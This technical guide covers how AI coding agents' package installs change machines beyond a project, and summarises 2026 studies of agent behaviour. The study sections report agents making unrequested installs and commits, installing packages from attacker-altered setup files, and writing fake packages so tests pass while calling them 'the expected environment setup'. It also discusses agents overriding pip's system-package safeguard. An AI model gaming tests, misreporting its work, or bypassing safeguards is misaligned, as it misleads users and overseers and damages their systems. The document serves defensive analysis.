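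Settings that make the override permanent need more care. ROS's *Pip installation after PEP 668*, a help page for a robotics framework, recommends setting the environment variable `PIP_BREAK_SYSTEM_PACKAGES` in the login profile, because ROS's dependency installer has to install pip packages globally as root. The error message from Homebrew, a package manager widely used on macOS, mentions a line in `pip.conf` that does the same. An agent that follows either suggestion for one project turns the check off for every later project. Running `pip config list` shows both settings.

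There is little evidence that agents use the override. helpwanted-dev's *Daemon-based hooks system for Claude Code* summarises a GitHub issue that proposes blocking `pip install --break-system-packages` and `sudo pip install` in Claude Code. The proposal shows that a developer thought the risk worth guarding against, but it doesn't report an actual case. Agents probably do use the option, though, because pip names it in the error message that the harness passes back to the model, and adding one flag is quicker than creating a virtual environment.

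In a container the damage is usually small, since rebuilding the image undoes it. Thomas and colleagues therefore expected some publishers of container images to leave the marker out, but PyPA now recommends keeping it in those images too.

### Global npm packages

npm installs global packages under a folder it calls the prefix. By default this is wherever Node.js is installed, often `/usr/local`. Besides the packages and their command links, npm puts manual pages there, in `share/man`. Each prefix holds only one top-level copy of a package, so `npm install -g` replaces whatever version was there before.

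A global package is mainly useful as a command. Node.js doesn't search the global folder when a program imports a library, so npm advises installing libraries locally and command-line tools globally. If a project has its own copy of a tool, npm puts the command in `node_modules/.bin`, and npm scripts use that copy instead of the global one. The global version matters when a person, an agent or a shell script calls the command directly.

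Some details of `npm install -g` can cause unexpected changes:

- Without a package name, the command installs the current folder as a global package. An agent that adds `-g` by mistake inside a project makes that project global.
- If the user gives no version, npm prefers one that supports the current Node.js, according to npm's documentation. The same command can therefore install different versions on two machines on the same day.
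- With `--force`, npm may overwrite files in the global folders that it didn't put there. An agent that adds this flag after an error could replace a command from another installer.

A common error is that the user has no permission to write to `/usr/local`. A July 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Common installation issues*, a help page for Claude Code, solves this by moving the prefix into the home folder:

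```
npm config set prefix ~/.npm-global
echo 'export PATH=~/.npm-global/bin:$PATH' >> ~/.bashrc
```

Changing npm's global install folder is sensible, and better than running npm with `sudo`. But it adds a line to `~/.npmrc` and another to `~/.bashrc`, and all later global installs go to the new folder. The old packages stay in `/usr/local`, but `npm ls -g` no longer lists them. The setting also conflicts with nvm, a tool for switching between Node.js versions, which prints a warning with instructions to remove the setting. To go back, the user runs `npm config delete prefix` and deletes the line from `~/.bashrc`.

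### How an upgrade for one project breaks another

Suppose a laptop has version 4.9.5 of the TypeScript compiler as a global package, and two projects use it. Neither lists TypeScript in its `package.json`. In project A, an agent writes code that needs a feature from TypeScript 5.0, and `tsc` reports a syntax error. The agent checks the version and runs this command:

`npm install -g typescript@5.9.3`

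Project A now compiles. Three weeks later, someone runs `build.sh` in project B, which calls `tsc`. Project B's `tsconfig.json` uses `suppressImplicitAnyIndexErrors`, an option that TypeScript 5.5 removed, so the build stops with an error.

Project B's Git history doesn't show the cause because nobody has changed the project. Project A's history shows the new code but not the upgrade. If the developer runs `git bisect`, which searches the history for the commit that introduced a fault, every commit in project B fails, including those that once worked, which is a good sign that the cause is outside the repository.

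The remaining evidence is on the machine. `npm ls -g` lists TypeScript 5.9.3 but not the version it replaced, and the date on `/usr/local/lib/node_modules/typescript` shows roughly when it changed. npm's own log of the install has probably been deleted. The agent's transcript contains the command and, in this case, the old version number. But the transcript belongs to project A, where someone debugging project B is unlikely to look.

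Going back with `npm install -g typescript@4.9.5` fixes project B and breaks project A again. A lasting solution is to give each project its own compiler. In project B, that means:

`npm install --save-dev --save-exact typescript@4.9.5`

Project A gets 5.9.3 in the same way, and each lockfile then records its project's version. The build script has to call `npx tsc`, since plain `tsc` still finds the global copy. An agent might instead delete the option from `tsconfig.json` and fix the resulting type errors. This can work, but the next global upgrade could break project B again.

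Anthropic's instructions for moving the prefix include a step that would have made this much easier to trace. Before changing anything, they save a list of the global packages:

`npm list -g --depth=0 > ~/npm-global-packages.txt`

A harness could run this before and after every `npm install -g` and keep the difference with the transcript.

### rustup, nvm and conda init

A toolchain is a compiler or language runtime together with the tools that come with it. Toolchain installers put it in the home folder and edit a shell profile to add it to PATH. Deleting the toolchain's files doesn't undo that edit.

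| Installer | What it adds to the shell profile | What removes it | If someone only deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| rustup (Rust) | `. "$HOME/.cargo/env"` | `rustup self uninstall` | Every new terminal prints an error |
| nvm (Node.js) | Lines that set `NVM_DIR` and load `nvm.sh` | Deleting `~/.nvm` and the lines by hand | The lines do nothing |
| conda (Python and other software) | A block between two marker comments | `conda init --reverse --all`, then deleting the folder | The block adds a missing folder to PATH |

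**rustup.** Rust's official installer downloads a script and runs it immediately. It puts toolchains in `~/.rustup` and commands such as `rustc` and `cargo` in `~/.cargo/bin`. According to the installer's opening message, as reproduced by the developer guide site Practicalli, it will edit the profile files `.profile`, `.bashrc` and `.zshenv`. The added line loads `~/.cargo/env`, a small script that puts `~/.cargo/bin` at the front of PATH. According to a comment in ctarx's copy of this script, in *cargo env*, the folder goes first in case it needs to override a copy of `rustc` that came with the system.

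According to rustup's manual, the installer normally refuses to continue if it finds Rust in `/usr`. The `-y` option skips that check. Agents often add `-y` so that an installer doesn't wait for an answer, and they can end up with two copies of Rust without seeing a warning. The `--no-modify-path` option stops the installer from editing shell profiles.

In a Rust forum thread, *Hello, I've accidentally deleted ~/.cargo and now I can't uninstall or reinstall*, a user deleted the folder without first uninstalling rustup. Each new terminal then printed `bash: /home/user/.cargo/env: No such file or directory`, and the user found the cause in three profile files. They couldn't run `rustup self uninstall` because the program had been in the deleted folder. Reinstalling rustup and then running that command should fix this. Anyone who removes the lines by hand should search for `.cargo/env` rather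 than the whole line, because older versions wrote `source` instead of `.`, according to another thread there, *Initial installer .profile syntax is not POSIX compatible*.

`rustup self uninstall` reverses the profile edits but also deletes all of `~/.cargo`, including programs the user installed with `cargo install`. An agent should use it to clean up only if Rust wasn't on the machine before.

rustup can also cause the same problem as the TypeScript upgrade. `rustup default nightly` switches to an experimental compiler for every project that doesn't choose its own, and the setting is in `~/.rustup`. `rustup default stable` switches back. It is better to use `cargo +nightly build`, which affects only one command, or to commit a `rust-toolchain.toml` file that names the compiler the project needs.

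**nvm.** The install script copies nvm's Git repository to `~/.nvm` and adds its lines to one of four profile files, according to nvm's documentation. The second of these lines loads the program:

`[ -s "$NVM_DIR/nvm.sh" ] && \. "$NVM_DIR/nvm.sh"`

The part before `&&` checks that the file exists, so a leftover line causes no error. nvm has no command to uninstall itself. Deleting `~/.nvm` also deletes every Node.js version nvm installed and their global packages, so a command like `cline` may disappear.

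**conda** manages Python and other software in separate environments. `conda init` writes a block to the shell profile that begins with `# >>> conda initialize >>>` and ends with `# <<< conda initialize <<<`. `conda init --reverse` uses these comments to find and remove the block. This has to happen before anyone deletes the conda folder, which contains the command. Adding `--dry-run --verbose` shows the changes without making them.

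By default, the block also activates conda's `base` environment in each new terminal, so `python` and `pip` run conda's copies in every project. pip normally works there without an override, because PEP 668 left conda environments unchanged. An agent that was blocked from installing into the system's Python might find that the same command works after `conda init`, but it installs the packages into an environment that all projects share.

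All these edits take effect only in new shells. An agent whose harness keeps one shell open may not find `cargo` right after installing it, and may decide that the install failed and try another installer. Running `. ~/.cargo/env` in the open shell is enough to fix this. On a machine that uses zsh, a search for leftovers or hostile lines should cover both `~/.zshenv` and `~/.zshrc`. rustup edits `~/.zshenv`, as does uv according to its source code on Docs.rs, and the attackers behind the Nx malware used `~/.zshrc`.

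### Debian maintainer scripts

On Debian and Ubuntu, an agent that needs a database or a C library usually runs `sudo apt install`. apt downloads the packages, and a lower-level program, dpkg, installs them. A package may contain up to four maintainer scripts, which dpkg runs as root:

| Script | When dpkg runs it | What it typically does |
|---|---|---|
| `preinst` | Before unpacking the files | Prepares for an upgrade, for example by moving old files |
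| `postinst` | After unpacking the files | Creates users, writes settings, starts services |
| `prerm` | Before deleting the files | Stops services |
| `postrm` | After deleting the files | Deletes settings and logs, if the user asked for a purge |

During an upgrade, dpkg runs scripts from both the old and the new version. It keeps the scripts of installed packages in `/var/lib/dpkg/info`, where anyone can read them.

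Suppose an agent runs `sudo apt install postgresql` because a project's tests need a database. The package's install scripts create a system user called `postgres`, an empty database under `/var/lib/postgresql` and settings under `/etc/postgresql`. They also start the server, which normally listens on port 5432, and set it to start at boot. If another project runs PostgreSQL in a container on the same port, that container will then fail to start.

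`sudo apt remove postgresql` leaves the server running, because the `postgresql` package contains no server and only depends on a versioned package such as `postgresql-17`. `sudo apt purge postgresql-17` removes the server and its settings, and asks whether to delete the databases too. An agent should check that the databases contain nothing the user needs before answering yes. Debian tests whether its packages clean up after removal, but these tests can't account for data that users have added.

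npm 12's approval list has no equivalent here. Debian relies on its maintainers to write safe scripts, which is reasonable for packages from Debian itself. A `.deb` file from another source can contain any script and also runs it as root. Google's package for Chrome, for instance, adds Google's own repository to the system so that apt can update the browser. Uninstalling the program that needed Chrome doesn't remove that repository.

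The file `/usr/sbin/policy-rc.d` in official Debian container images stops packages from starting services during an install. In these containers, the PostgreSQL scripts create the same user and files, but the agent has to start the server itself.

### Shared caches

These are the default cache folders on Linux. macOS uses the same paths for npm, uv and Cargo, but puts the pip and Playwright folders under `~/Library/Caches`.

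| Tool | Default folder | What empties it |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `~/.npm` | `npm cache clean --force` |
| pip | `~/.cache/pip` | `pip cache purge` |
| uv | `~/.cache/uv` | `uv cache clean` |
| Cargo | `~/.cargo/registry` and `~/.cargo/git` | Deleting these two folders |
| Playwright (browser automation) | `~/.cache/ms-playwright` | `npx playwright uninstall --all` |

Emptying a package cache is usually safe, because the tool downloads or builds the files again when it needs them. Rebuilding can take much longer than expected if pip has to recompile large packages, and downloading fails if the registry has since deleted that version. According to npm, clearing its cache should never be necessary except to free disk space, which is why the command requires `--force`. A cached copy of a malicious package, the exception described in the last section, is also a good reason to clear the cache.

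Clearing the Cargo and Playwright caches needs more care. Cargo's cache is in the same folder as the user's Rust commands, so deleting all of `~/.cargo` causes the error from the forum thread. Playwright's folder contains the browsers themselves, so deleting it makes tests fail until someone runs `npx playwright install` again. With `--with-deps`, that command also installs system libraries through apt, and emptying the cache doesn't remove them.

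### How a cache carries a bad file into another project

npm checks each file against a checksum when it puts the file in the cache and again when it takes it out. If a disk error damages an archive, npm notices and downloads it again. A package that was malicious from the start still passes both checks.

pip's cache can spread a different kind of fault. Once pip has built a wheel, it reuses it in other projects with the same Python version. If an agent sets unusual compiler options for project A, the next project to install that version may get the resulting binary as well. `pip cache remove psycopg2` deletes one package's cached wheels, and `pip install --force-reinstall --no-cache-dir psycopg2` rebuilds the package in the current environment.

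uv saves space by sharing files between projects. On common Linux file systems such as ext4, it normally creates hard links, which means that the file in the cache and the file in the project's environment are the same data on disk under two names. An agent that opens a library file in `site-packages` and adds a line for debugging may therefore change the cache and every other project that uses that version. Neither Git nor the lockfile shows this. Setting `UV_LINK_MODE=copy` gives each project its own copy. To repair the damage, the user runs `uv cache clean` for the package and reinstalls it in each affected project.

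### How a warm cache hides a missing dependency

A package cache can hide missing steps in setup instructions. Suppose an agent installs PostgreSQL's development files while working on project A, and pip builds psycopg2 and caches the wheel. Someone later removes the development files. Installing psycopg2 for project B still succeeds, because pip reuses the cached wheel and never looks for `pg_config`. If the agent then writes a README for project B that omits the development files, the install will fail on a colleague's machine or a new build server that has neither the files nor the wheel.

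Playwright has the same problem. If project A has already downloaded a matching browser, project B's tests pass even though nobody added `npx playwright install` to its setup.

npm's cache doesn't hide a missing package in this way, because a program can only import packages from `node_modules`. The folder's layout can do so, however. npm usually puts transitive dependencies at the top level of `node_modules`, next to the direct ones. If a project lists only chalk 1.1.3, its code can still import ansi-styles, which chalk brought with it. The import breaks if a later version of chalk no longer needs ansi-styles. npm calls these phantom dependencies and recommends that package authors develop with `--install-strategy=linked`, a layout that gives the project access only to the packages it declares.

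The best test is to install the project in a new container. Where that isn't possible, an agent can point the tools at empty folders, which leaves the shared caches alone:

```
npm_config_cache=$(mktemp -d) npm ci
pip install --no-cache-dir -r requirements.txt
PLAYWRIGHT_BROWSERS_PATH=$(mktemp -d) npx playwright test
```

The pip command should run in a new virtual environment, since pip skips packages that are already installed. If the Playwright command reports a missing browser, the project's setup has to include the download. These commands don't detect system libraries that the setup omits if the machine already has them, so a new container is still the more reliable test.

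## What experiments show about agents that install packages

The cases so far show what an install can do to a machine, but not how often coding agents run into trouble with installs. In 2026, several research groups counted how often agents change a machine without being asked and how often they choose the wrong package or version. None measured what else a correct install changes on the machine.

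### Installs nobody asked for

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,427 small tasks built from 115 real Python projects. Some ask the agent to write a missing function, others to move or delete files, and others to run or test an existing function. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno) with three models each. Each pair of agent and model did a sample of 1,000 tasks.

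One of their eleven measures, environment integrity, covers changes to the machine or the repository's state that the task didn't need. Such changes include installing a package, changing PATH, creating a virtual environment, stopping a service and making a Git commit. They used a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check the log of each run for these changes.

The 53% in the paper's abstract comes from one combination, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the tasks that asked it to run or test a function. It is the highest of 30 figures, and the next highest is 28%. These are some of the others:

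| Agent and model | Writing a function | Moving or deleting files | Running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 15.5% | 53.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 3.2% | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.0% |

The rates are higher for running and testing code, probably because agents need more tools for these tasks. For OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge flagged 67% of the testing tasks and 39% of the running tasks. The rates for smolagents may be low because the researchers didn't give it a terminal tool. All the tested models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

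The researchers don't report how many of the flagged runs included an install, so none of these percentages is an install rate. In one example, the agent only had to complete a function in sumy, a text-summarising library. It did so, but also ran `pip install Pygments`, made an editable install of the project, changed a test file and ran several Git commands that altered the repository's history.

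Some of the flagged installs may have been reasonable. An editable install is a normal way to let tests import a project, and many developers would want an agent to run the tests. The judge is likely to flag these installs too, because its instructions list package installs as an example of a violation. Most of the extra packages were probably unnecessary, though, since the researchers had already installed the libraries each project needs.

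It is also unclear how reliable the judge is. It agreed with the majority vote of three human labellers on 92.5% of 200 logs, but violations were rare in this sample, so a judge that always answered "no" would have done at least as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Do and colleagues attribute the low value to the rarity of violations.

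If both figures come from the same 200 labels, the judge and the people disagreed on 15 logs. They can't have flagged any of the same logs, because even one shared flag would have made kappa positive. The sample therefore gives no evidence that a person would agree with the judge's flags.

A judge that reads logs also can't see what a hook did. If `pip install` started a build that added a line to `~/.bashrc`, the log would normally contain only pip's usual messages. The judge might flag the install, but it couldn't tell whether the install was harmful.

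Agents also add packages when a request describes a feature without naming a package. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) wrote 60 such tasks for six package systems, including npm, PyPI and Java's Maven. One task asks for a Python project for heavy array and matrix computations, which suggests the NumPy library but doesn't name it. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 added the expected package in 146 of 180 runs, and the open-source agent OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 139 of 180.

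Most people who ask for matrix computations in Python would expect NumPy, so installing it isn't misbehaviour. But a request that names no package can easily lead to an install, and a harness rule that only checks the user's request for the word "install" would miss it.

### Old versions

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied whether agents choose current versions. They call a dependency stale if its entry in the manifest doesn't allow the newest release. Opus 5.5 declared a stale dependency in 42 of its 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%).

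Most of these cases come from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated workflows, where both agents wrote outdated versions in all 30 runs, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1. GitHub Actions has no command for adding a dependency, so the agents wrote the version from memory. Without these runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

On npm and PyPI, neither agent declared a stale version, because commands such as `npm install` and `uv add` look up the newest release. Agents should therefore add packages with the package manager rather than by editing the manifest. On Maven, the agent that looked up versions more often declared stale ones less often. Opus checked Maven's registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs and declared a stale version in 6. DeepSeek checked it in 14 runs and declared a stale version in 19.

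The researchers also built YUL, a tool that checks each dependency before the agent writes it to the manifest. If the version is stale, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use. With YUL, 39 of 42 stale Opus runs and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs ended on the newest release.

The newest release isn't always the safest. On the morning of the LiteLLM attack, YUL would have rejected the safe version 1.82.6 and recommended the malicious one that had just replaced it. YUL would be safer if it recommended the newest release that is at least a day old, with an exception for urgent fixes, although Sharma and colleagues object that waiting periods keep projects on old versions for longer.

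### Vague requests

Agents can also change the wrong dependency because the user's request is unclear. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 tasks from DevOps (building, releasing and running software). They wrote each task in 32 ways, from fully specific to very vague, and ran all 2,208 prompts with five combinations of agent and model. The agents could act without asking for approval.

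Seven of the tasks concern dependencies and project settings, and most of these involve removing something, such as an unused package. Agents did more than required in 37.6% of the runs on these seven tasks. This rate doesn't measure how often agents install packages unasked, because the tasks weren't about that. The researchers emulated the package managers' commands for changing dependencies, so no real install hook could run.

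The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs went beyond the intended target or scope, but these percentages exclude runs in which the agent changed nothing. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

Identifying the target exactly in the prompt had the clearest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% did what the user wanted and nothing more when the prompt identified the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Results were almost the same whether the prompt placed the task on a test system or on a shared one where mistakes would affect other people.

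Asking an agent to "remove pytest-cov from the development dependencies" is much safer than asking it to "remove the old test package". Some agents ask when they are unsure, but users can't rely on this. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of all runs, while OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 did so in 1.7%.

A mistake like this is usually easy to reverse, because it changes the manifest and the lockfile, which Git tracks. In an npm project with no other uncommitted changes to these files, these commands restore both and reinstall the locked packages:

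```
git restore package.json package-lock.json
npm ci
```

### Setup instructions that lead to the wrong package

In the tests described so far, nobody was trying to mislead the agent. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested what happens when an attacker has changed a project's documentation or configuration to point to an unsafe package. In twelve scenarios, they asked each agent to read the project's files, install its dependencies and check that the project worked, without mentioning security in the prompt.

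Experiments run in June 2026 covered nine combinations of harness and model, with 10 or 30 runs per scenario. A run counted as safe only if the agent avoided or flagged the unsafe package before installing it. Later warnings didn't count because an install hook could already have run.

This table adds up the safe runs for each harness across its models:

| What the project's files pointed to | Claude Code | Copilot CLI | Codex CLI | Cursor |
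|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 89 of 90 | 60 of 60 | 90 of 90 | 29 of 30 |
| A plausible variant of a real name | 72 of 90 | 55 of 60 | 88 of 90 | 2 of 30 |
| An untrusted package server on the same machine | 13 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| An untrusted package server on the internet | 10 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| An extra package server listed in the requirements file | 13 of 30 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
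| A version with a known security flaw | 0 of 90 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 30 |

Agents were good at noticing wrong package names but bad at noticing wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have read many warnings about misspelled packages, while extra package servers are common in legitimate company projects, which is plausible but untested. They also note that an agent could reasonably mistake a server on the same machine for a developer's own copy of the registry, so the low numbers in that row are less worrying than the others.

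The columns don't rank the four products, because each harness ran different models. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the same model on the same project in two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the server on the same machine in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. When the server was on the internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to avoid it in all 10 runs with Claude Code but avoided it in all 10 with Copilot CLI.

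These results show that the harness matters, but not which part of it. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, and the security advice in Copilot CLI's built-in prompt. But they ran every agent non-interactively, so nobody could answer an approval prompt, and they didn't test either feature separately.

When Opus 4.8 refused to use the untrusted server, it had usually downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code, which would have collected credentials. Other agents could do the same, and should download with `--only-binary :all:` so that pip doesn't run any build code.

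No agent refused a version with a known flaw. After installing it, Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and in 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI, while the other seven combinations of model and tool never mentioned it. A warning after installation is still useful, because a vulnerable library usually does no harm until the program uses the faulty part, so the developer has time to update it.

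Whether an agent warns the user also depends on what the package manager prints. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable versions for each package manager, pip and Cargo printed no warning, and neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned a flaw. npm printed a security notice after each install. Opus told the user about it all 20 times, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

In tests with npm, an untrusted server supplied a package with a `postinstall` script that collected the names of environment variables. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 installed it without comment. Opus refused when the server was on the internet, but installed the package from a local server and warned the user only afterwards. The tests took place a month before the release of npm 12, which would have skipped the script by default.

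### How well prompts and checks prevent bad installs

Security instructions helped, but only with the risks they mentioned. In a separate test with five runs per model, the three Codex models never noticed the extra server in the requirements file when the prompt had no such instructions, although they had noticed it in 9 of 30 runs in the main test. When the prompt told them to check where packages come from, they noticed the server in 93% of runs but still installed the vulnerable version every time. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10, although the researchers tried this with only one package.

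Asking for a review after the install also worked. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from the untrusted server in all 10 runs, then identified it each time when the user asked for a quick security check. Such a review is worthwhile, but by then the package may have stolen any credentials it could read.

Bagmar and Saraf recommend a fixed check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. They wrote one for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It examines each `pip install` command before the command runs, and blocks it if the package's name resembles that of a popular package, the source is unfamiliar, or a public database lists a flaw in the requested version. The check caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried. It missed one in which an error message suggested a package to install, but every agent had refused to install that package even without the check.

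The researchers had built the check for these same scenarios, which makes the result less impressive. To estimate false alarms, they ran its name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, and it flagged five. The check reads only the `pip install` command and the requirements files named in it, so it misses installs through `uv sync`.

The check also would have let through the malicious release in the LiteLLM attack until the vulnerability database listed it. The release had the right name, came from PyPI and belonged to a package that had existed for years.

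The study did not compare agents with people, who also miss untrusted sources. Most scenarios used a single example package, so rates might differ for other packages. Companies can also update a model without renaming it, so repeating the test today might give different numbers.

### Stand-ins for packages the agent can't get

When an agent can't get the package it needs, for example because it is on a company server the agent can't reach, it could report the problem or write a fake package with the same name so that the tests pass. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a project report from Uppsala University, measured how often agents write the fake package.

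Matter created small projects that needed a package no agent could obtain. If the tests passed at the end, the agent must have written a replacement or changed the tests. SetupX, a research agent that prepares software projects to run, did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in its prompt. In one of those 15, the agent mentioned the rule and then described its replacement as "the expected environment setup".

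Putting the rule in the project's `CONTRIBUTING.md` helped even less, with fakes in 21 of 24 runs, partly because many agents never opened the file. All these runs used the model Qwen3.5-Plus.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test ways of preventing this. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent got the tests to pass anyway:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
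|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating, and a tool for reporting problems | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a specific rule against replacing missing packages | 2 | 0 |
| A specific rule in the prompt, and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The rule has to say exactly what the agent must not do, and the agent needs a clear way to stop. The harness also affects whether agents cheat. Matter added the last combination to SetupX and to Repo2Run, a similar agent, keeping each agent's usual text format for commands. The agents still cheated in 7 of 16 runs with SetupX and in all 16 with Repo2Run.

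The rate for SetupX fell to zero when the agent could report the problem through a proper tool call. Matter also had to replace Repo2Run's original prompt, which put more emphasis on passing the tests.

These numbers are small and come from only two models and two kinds of missing package, but the finding is still worth acting on because a fake package can be hard to spot. It can appear in `pip list` under the real name, and the harness may report success. If the agent installed it in an environment that several projects share, the other projects will import it too.

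If pip installed the fake from a local folder, it recorded this in the package's `direct_url.json`. This command, run inside `site-packages`, lists every package that came from a local file or folder:

`grep -l 'file://' *.dist-info/direct_url.json`

The project's own editable install will normally appear on the list, so only unfamiliar names need checking. An agent that copied the files straight into `site-packages` would leave no such record. `pip uninstall` removes a fake package that pip installed, but the agent's source folder may remain and have to be deleted by hand. The tests should then fail again, which is the correct result until someone supplies the real package.

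Requesting a nonexistent package from the registry is a separate problem from writing a fake one, and it is dangerous because an attacker could register the name. Bagmar and Saraf tested for this with a project that used Celery, a popular Python library, but didn't list it as a dependency. All seven models identified the correct package name in every run. Less well-known libraries would be a harder test.

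### Side effects outside the project

None of these studies shows how often an agent's ordinary install adds a line to a shell profile or replaces a global tool. Do and colleagues compared each project's files with the originals after a run, but they judged changes to the rest of the machine only from the agents' logs. Ji and colleagues compared files before and after each run, but the install commands were emulated, so there were no real side effects to find.

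Bagmar and Saraf came closest to measuring what agents' package installs change outside the lockfile. In their tests of package names, they compared the state of the host machine before and after each run, but only to check that the run hadn't affected the machine outside its temporary folder. They counted any run that had as failed. Making the same comparison inside a container, with ordinary packages, would measure the changes that installs make.

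Teams can make this comparison themselves if their agent works in a Docker container. Docker can list every file that has changed since the container started. For a container called `agent-run`, the command is:

`docker diff agent-run`

`docker diff` lists a container's added files with `A`, changed files with `C` and deleted files with `D`. If an agent working as root installed PostgreSQL's development files and then built psycopg2, the list would include new files in `/usr/include/postgresql` and `/root/.cache/pip`, which don't appear in the project's lockfile or Git history. It would also include `/root/.bashrc` if that file had changed.

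Someone has to run the command before deleting the container. The command leaves out folders that the container shares with the host, which often include the project itself, but Git shows much of what changed there. It also doesn't show running processes or anything the install sent over the network.

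## Agent checkpoints, YoloFS and HerAgent: what they can undo after an install

`docker diff` lists what an install changed but can't undo it. Several coding agents save checkpoints while they work, and the user can return to one from a menu. These checkpoints work well for undoing mistakes in source code but miss most of what an install changes. Two research systems from 2026, YoloFS and HerAgent, save much more. YoloFS is a filesystem for Linux, and HerAgent sets up projects inside containers.

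### What product checkpoints save

Claude Code copies a file before one of its own editing tools changes it. According to its documentation, it creates a checkpoint for every prompt, and the `/rewind` menu can restore the code, the conversation or both. The checkpoints leave out changes made by shell commands such as `npm install` and `pip install`. After a session with only installs, the menu doesn't offer to restore the code.

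Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, uses the same design. According to its help page *Checkpoints and rewind*, updated in November 2026, checkpoints exclude changes made by shell commands and by MCP tools, which are external tools that connect to an agent through a shared protocol.

Kilo Code, an agent for VS Code and other editors, takes snapshots of the project folder. According to Kilo Code's *Checkpoints*, it takes them before and after each step of the model and stores them in a second Git repository under `~/.local/share/kilo/snapshot`. The snapshots cover changes made by any program, such as npm or pip, but they follow the project's ignore rules and so leave out `node_modules` and usually `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and keys. If the project isn't a Git repository, Kilo takes no snapshots, and going back only rewinds the conversation.

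With any other agent, it is worth checking whether the undo feature covers shell commands. The open-source agent OpenDev, for example, keeps an operation log that tracks file changes for rollback (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*). Such a log can reverse an install only if it includes the files that the package manager wrote.

### One install under both designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to store a web app's data in SQLite. The project is a Git repository that ignores `node_modules`. It also contains a small Rust module, but the machine has no Rust compiler. The agent edits `src/store.js` with its editing tool and then runs these commands:

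```
npm install better-sqlite3
npm install-scripts approve better-sqlite3
npm rebuild
npm install -g typescript@5.9.3
curl -sSf https://sh.rustup.rs | sh -s -- -y
```

The user doesn't like the result and returns to the checkpoint before the request. None of the three products' help pages works through an install, so this table applies their rules to the session:

| What the session changed | Claude Code and Kiro | Kilo Code |
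|---|---|---|
| `src/store.js` | Returns | Returns |
| `package.json`: the new dependency and the script approval | Stays, with an exception described below | Returns |
| `package-lock.json` | Stays | Returns |
| `node_modules`, including the compiled binary | Stays | Stays, because Git ignores it |
| Caches in the home folder | Stay | Stay |
| The global TypeScript compiler | Stays | Stays |
| The Rust toolchain and its lines in the shell profiles | Stay | Stay |

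Both designs leave the project in a mixed state. With Claude Code or Kiro, the code no longer uses better-sqlite3, but `package.json` still lists it and allows its install script to run. If the user had no other uncommitted changes in the two npm files, `git restore` followed by `npm ci` fixes this.

After a Kilo Code revert, `git status` shows a clean project, but better-sqlite3 is still in `node_modules`. If the agent's next attempt imports the package by mistake, the tests will pass on this machine and fail on a colleague's. Running `npm ci` after reverting prevents that, because it deletes `node_modules` and reinstalls what the lockfile lists.

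The global compiler and the Rust toolchain need their own uninstall commands in all three products.

Claude Code's guide for developers who build their own agents with its software describes the exception for `package.json`. A rewind also undoes a shell command's changes to a file if an editing tool had already modified that file in the main conversation. If the agent edited `package.json` to add a test command and then ran `npm install`, the rewind removes both changes, but the lockfile still lists the package until someone runs `npm install` again. If the agent ran `npm install` first, Claude Code's saved copy of `package.json` should already contain the new dependency, so the rewind would leave it there.

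No product in the table removes a line that an installer adds to a shell profile such as `~/.bashrc`. If the agent adds the line with its editing tool, Claude Code should be able to remove it, because Claude Code's documentation doesn't limit checkpoints to the project folder. A user can therefore ask the agent to run rustup with `--no-modify-path` and then add the PATH line with its editing tool. This doesn't help with Kilo Code, whose snapshots cover only the project folder.

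Claude Code also skips links when it restores files, and warns how many files it skipped. This affects people who link to dotfiles kept in a Git repository, although they can restore those with Git. It also affects pnpm projects, because pnpm, like uv, hard-links packages from a shared store. If an agent adds a debugging line to a library file in such a project, the rewind leaves the line in place. It usually leaves edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) too.

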